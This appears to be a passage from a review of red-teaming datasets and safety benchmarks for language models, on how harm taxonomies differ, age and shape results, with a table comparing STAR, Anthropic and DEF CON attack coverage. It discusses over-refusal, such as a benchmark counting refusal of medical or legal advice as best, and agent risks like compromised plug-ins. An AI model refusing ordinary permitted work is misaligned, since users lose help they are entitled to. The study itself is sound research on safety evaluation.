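People who write prompts to fill categories have little reason to look for harms outside those categories. Even reviewers who sorted the Anthropic attacks after they were written often needed the tag "Other". *Do-Not-Answer* assumes that a model can't operate other software, which excludes much of what agents now do.

Lists made for agents also need additions. *ATBench* (2026), a safety test for agents, classifies each unsafe episode by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed, with 32 categories in all. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) adapts this taxonomy to two agent systems. For OpenClaw, the researchers had to add categories to all three parts, because the original list had not highlighted risks such as confusion over who sent an instruction, or compromised plug-ins.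 They could see what was missing because they knew the system they were testing, but a gap is much harder to notice when nobody has thought of the harm.

A list drawn from laws and policies can also go out of date when those laws and policies change. One of the eight government documents behind AIR-Bench was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. OpenAI removed its specific rule on military uses in January 2024, and later versions of GPT-3.5 refused fewer than 10% of the benchmark's prompts on that subject. Zeng and colleagues planned regular updates to keep up with such changes.

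### Whose categories?

Taxonomies often divide the same harms differently. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a list from the Allen Institute for AI, describes 26 taxonomies. Self-harm, for example, is a main category in OpenAI's moderation scheme, but the developers of Llama 2 grouped it with defamation and discrimination, and another scheme puts it under abuse and violence.

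Lists of harm categories also sometimes differ in what they count as harmful. BeaverTails labels a chatbot's claim to feel lonely as safe. Wang and colleagues object that such replies could lead to emotional manipulation, and their dataset, *Do-Not-Answer*, has 50 questions that treat the chatbot as a human. A standard taxonomy would make results easier to compare, which is why *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic, adopts the one from MLCommons. It also notes that many organisations still use their own definitions. But if every test used the same list, they would all share any mistakes and omissions in it.

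The categories also reflect value judgements. GPT-4 gave safe replies to 99% of the prompts in *ALERT* but only 82% of those about cannabis, which is legal in some countries. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest leaving that category out where it doesn't fit local rules. AIR-Bench counts a refusal as the best response in every category, including requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law. Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests for such advice. Zeng and colleagues treat this as a gap, since Anthropic's own policy restricts such uses. But a model that refused every medical question would be much less useful and not obviously safer. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark tests the model alone, whereas a real product may add human oversight.

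### Definitions that come with the data

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people who reuse a dataset usually also adopt its definition of harm. One interviewee, who scored chatbot replies with a classifier from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, said their work had inherited that study's definition of toxicity. Others sampled from BeaverTails or AdvBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, so they worked within those datasets' categories.

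People who reuse an attack set also choose which of its prompts to include. One interviewee took mostly prompts about illegal activity, which he considered "most important and most straightforward", and gave less attention to fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright violation. Those prompts are a large part of HarmBench, so a score on his version can't be compared directly with a score on the original.

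Building a dataset from scratch doesn't avoid the problem. One team collected stigmas for a new dataset and kept those that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the US. The study's 22 interviewees all had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from other fields. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is a better guide to academic practice than to what companies do.

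One interviewee had fixed 22 categories before people attacked a model in Spanish and Basque, while another had grouped real users' attacks into six types afterwards. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that fixing categories in advance may miss unexpected harms, but that finding them afterwards depends more on the judgement of the person sorting the attacks.

### Prompts that real users might not write

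Top-down collections need prompts for categories where few real examples exist, so researchers often generate the prompts. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench contain far more openly incriminating phrases than real attackers would use. A model may refuse a prompt because of these phrases but comply with the same request in ordinary language.

Generated text can sometimes substitute for text written by people. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used language models to rewrite harmful posts from the forum 4chan. Tests on 184 pairs found no significant difference between the originals and the rewritten versions. But rewriting a real post while keeping its meaning is easier than inventing what someone might ask.

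Researchers can also start from recorded incidents. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) took 13 incidents involving AI in education and used a language model to write five harmful prompts for each. This bases the prompts on real events, but the mix of topics depends on which incidents people reported. Of the 65 prompts, 37 were about academic dishonesty.

### Assigned areas with a free choice of method

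A mixed design assigns each attacker an area and lets them decide how to attack it. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*, where 225 people produced 8,360 conversations. For each attempt, a program randomly filled in a template that specified which rule of a safety policy to make the model break, how aggressive the attack should be and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a group to target. Attackers chose the topic and wording, and were paid for their time, so they gained nothing by rushing. Afterwards they noted whether the model had broken any other rules.

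Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of up to 4,000 conversations from *STAR*, the Anthropic collection and DEF CON 2023, along with real conversations in which users had flagged a model's behaviour. A program grouped the conversations into 20 clusters by meaning. The table gives the share of each sample that fell in selected clusters, and its last row gives the entropy measure across all 20.

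| Cluster | *STAR* | Anthropic | DEF CON 2023 | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 25.5% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Racism | 16.2% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14.2% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Help with malicious acts | 1.0% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data | 0.2% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.8% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |
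| Images and software | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 13.5% |
| Equivalent number of equally filled clusters | 9.8 | 10.7 | 12.7 | 11.4 |

The assigned instructions directed attacks to the areas the researchers had chosen but did not widen coverage by this measure. About 42% of the *STAR* conversations fell into the two clusters on bias and racism, compared with 6% of the Anthropic attacks. Weidinger and colleagues claim improved coverage in their abstract but elsewhere describe it as similar to that of the other collections, and the cluster counts fit the second description better. None of the three red-teaming collections closely matched the conversations that real users had flagged.

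Within the chosen area, the attacks were spread fairly evenly across combinations of race and gender, except for groups such as Hispanic men, for which the researchers could not recruit enough people. The even spread let the researchers test whether the model treated particular combinations differently. Neither race nor gender made a significant difference on its own, but the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A collection with only a few attacks on each group could easily have missed this difference.

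The program also ensured that most judges of these attacks belonged to the targeted group. Those judges found that the model broke the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, while judges from outside the group found violations in 41%. The measured failure rate therefore depends on who judges the harm, even when a list of categories ensures that the harm gets tested.

Weidinger and colleagues note that specialists may find detailed instructions restrictive, and suggest offering them as starting points. They also compared *STAR* with collections that other people had gathered using different models, so the instructions were not the only difference. A fairer test would randomly give people either open or detailed instructions for attacking the same model, much as Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned question writers.
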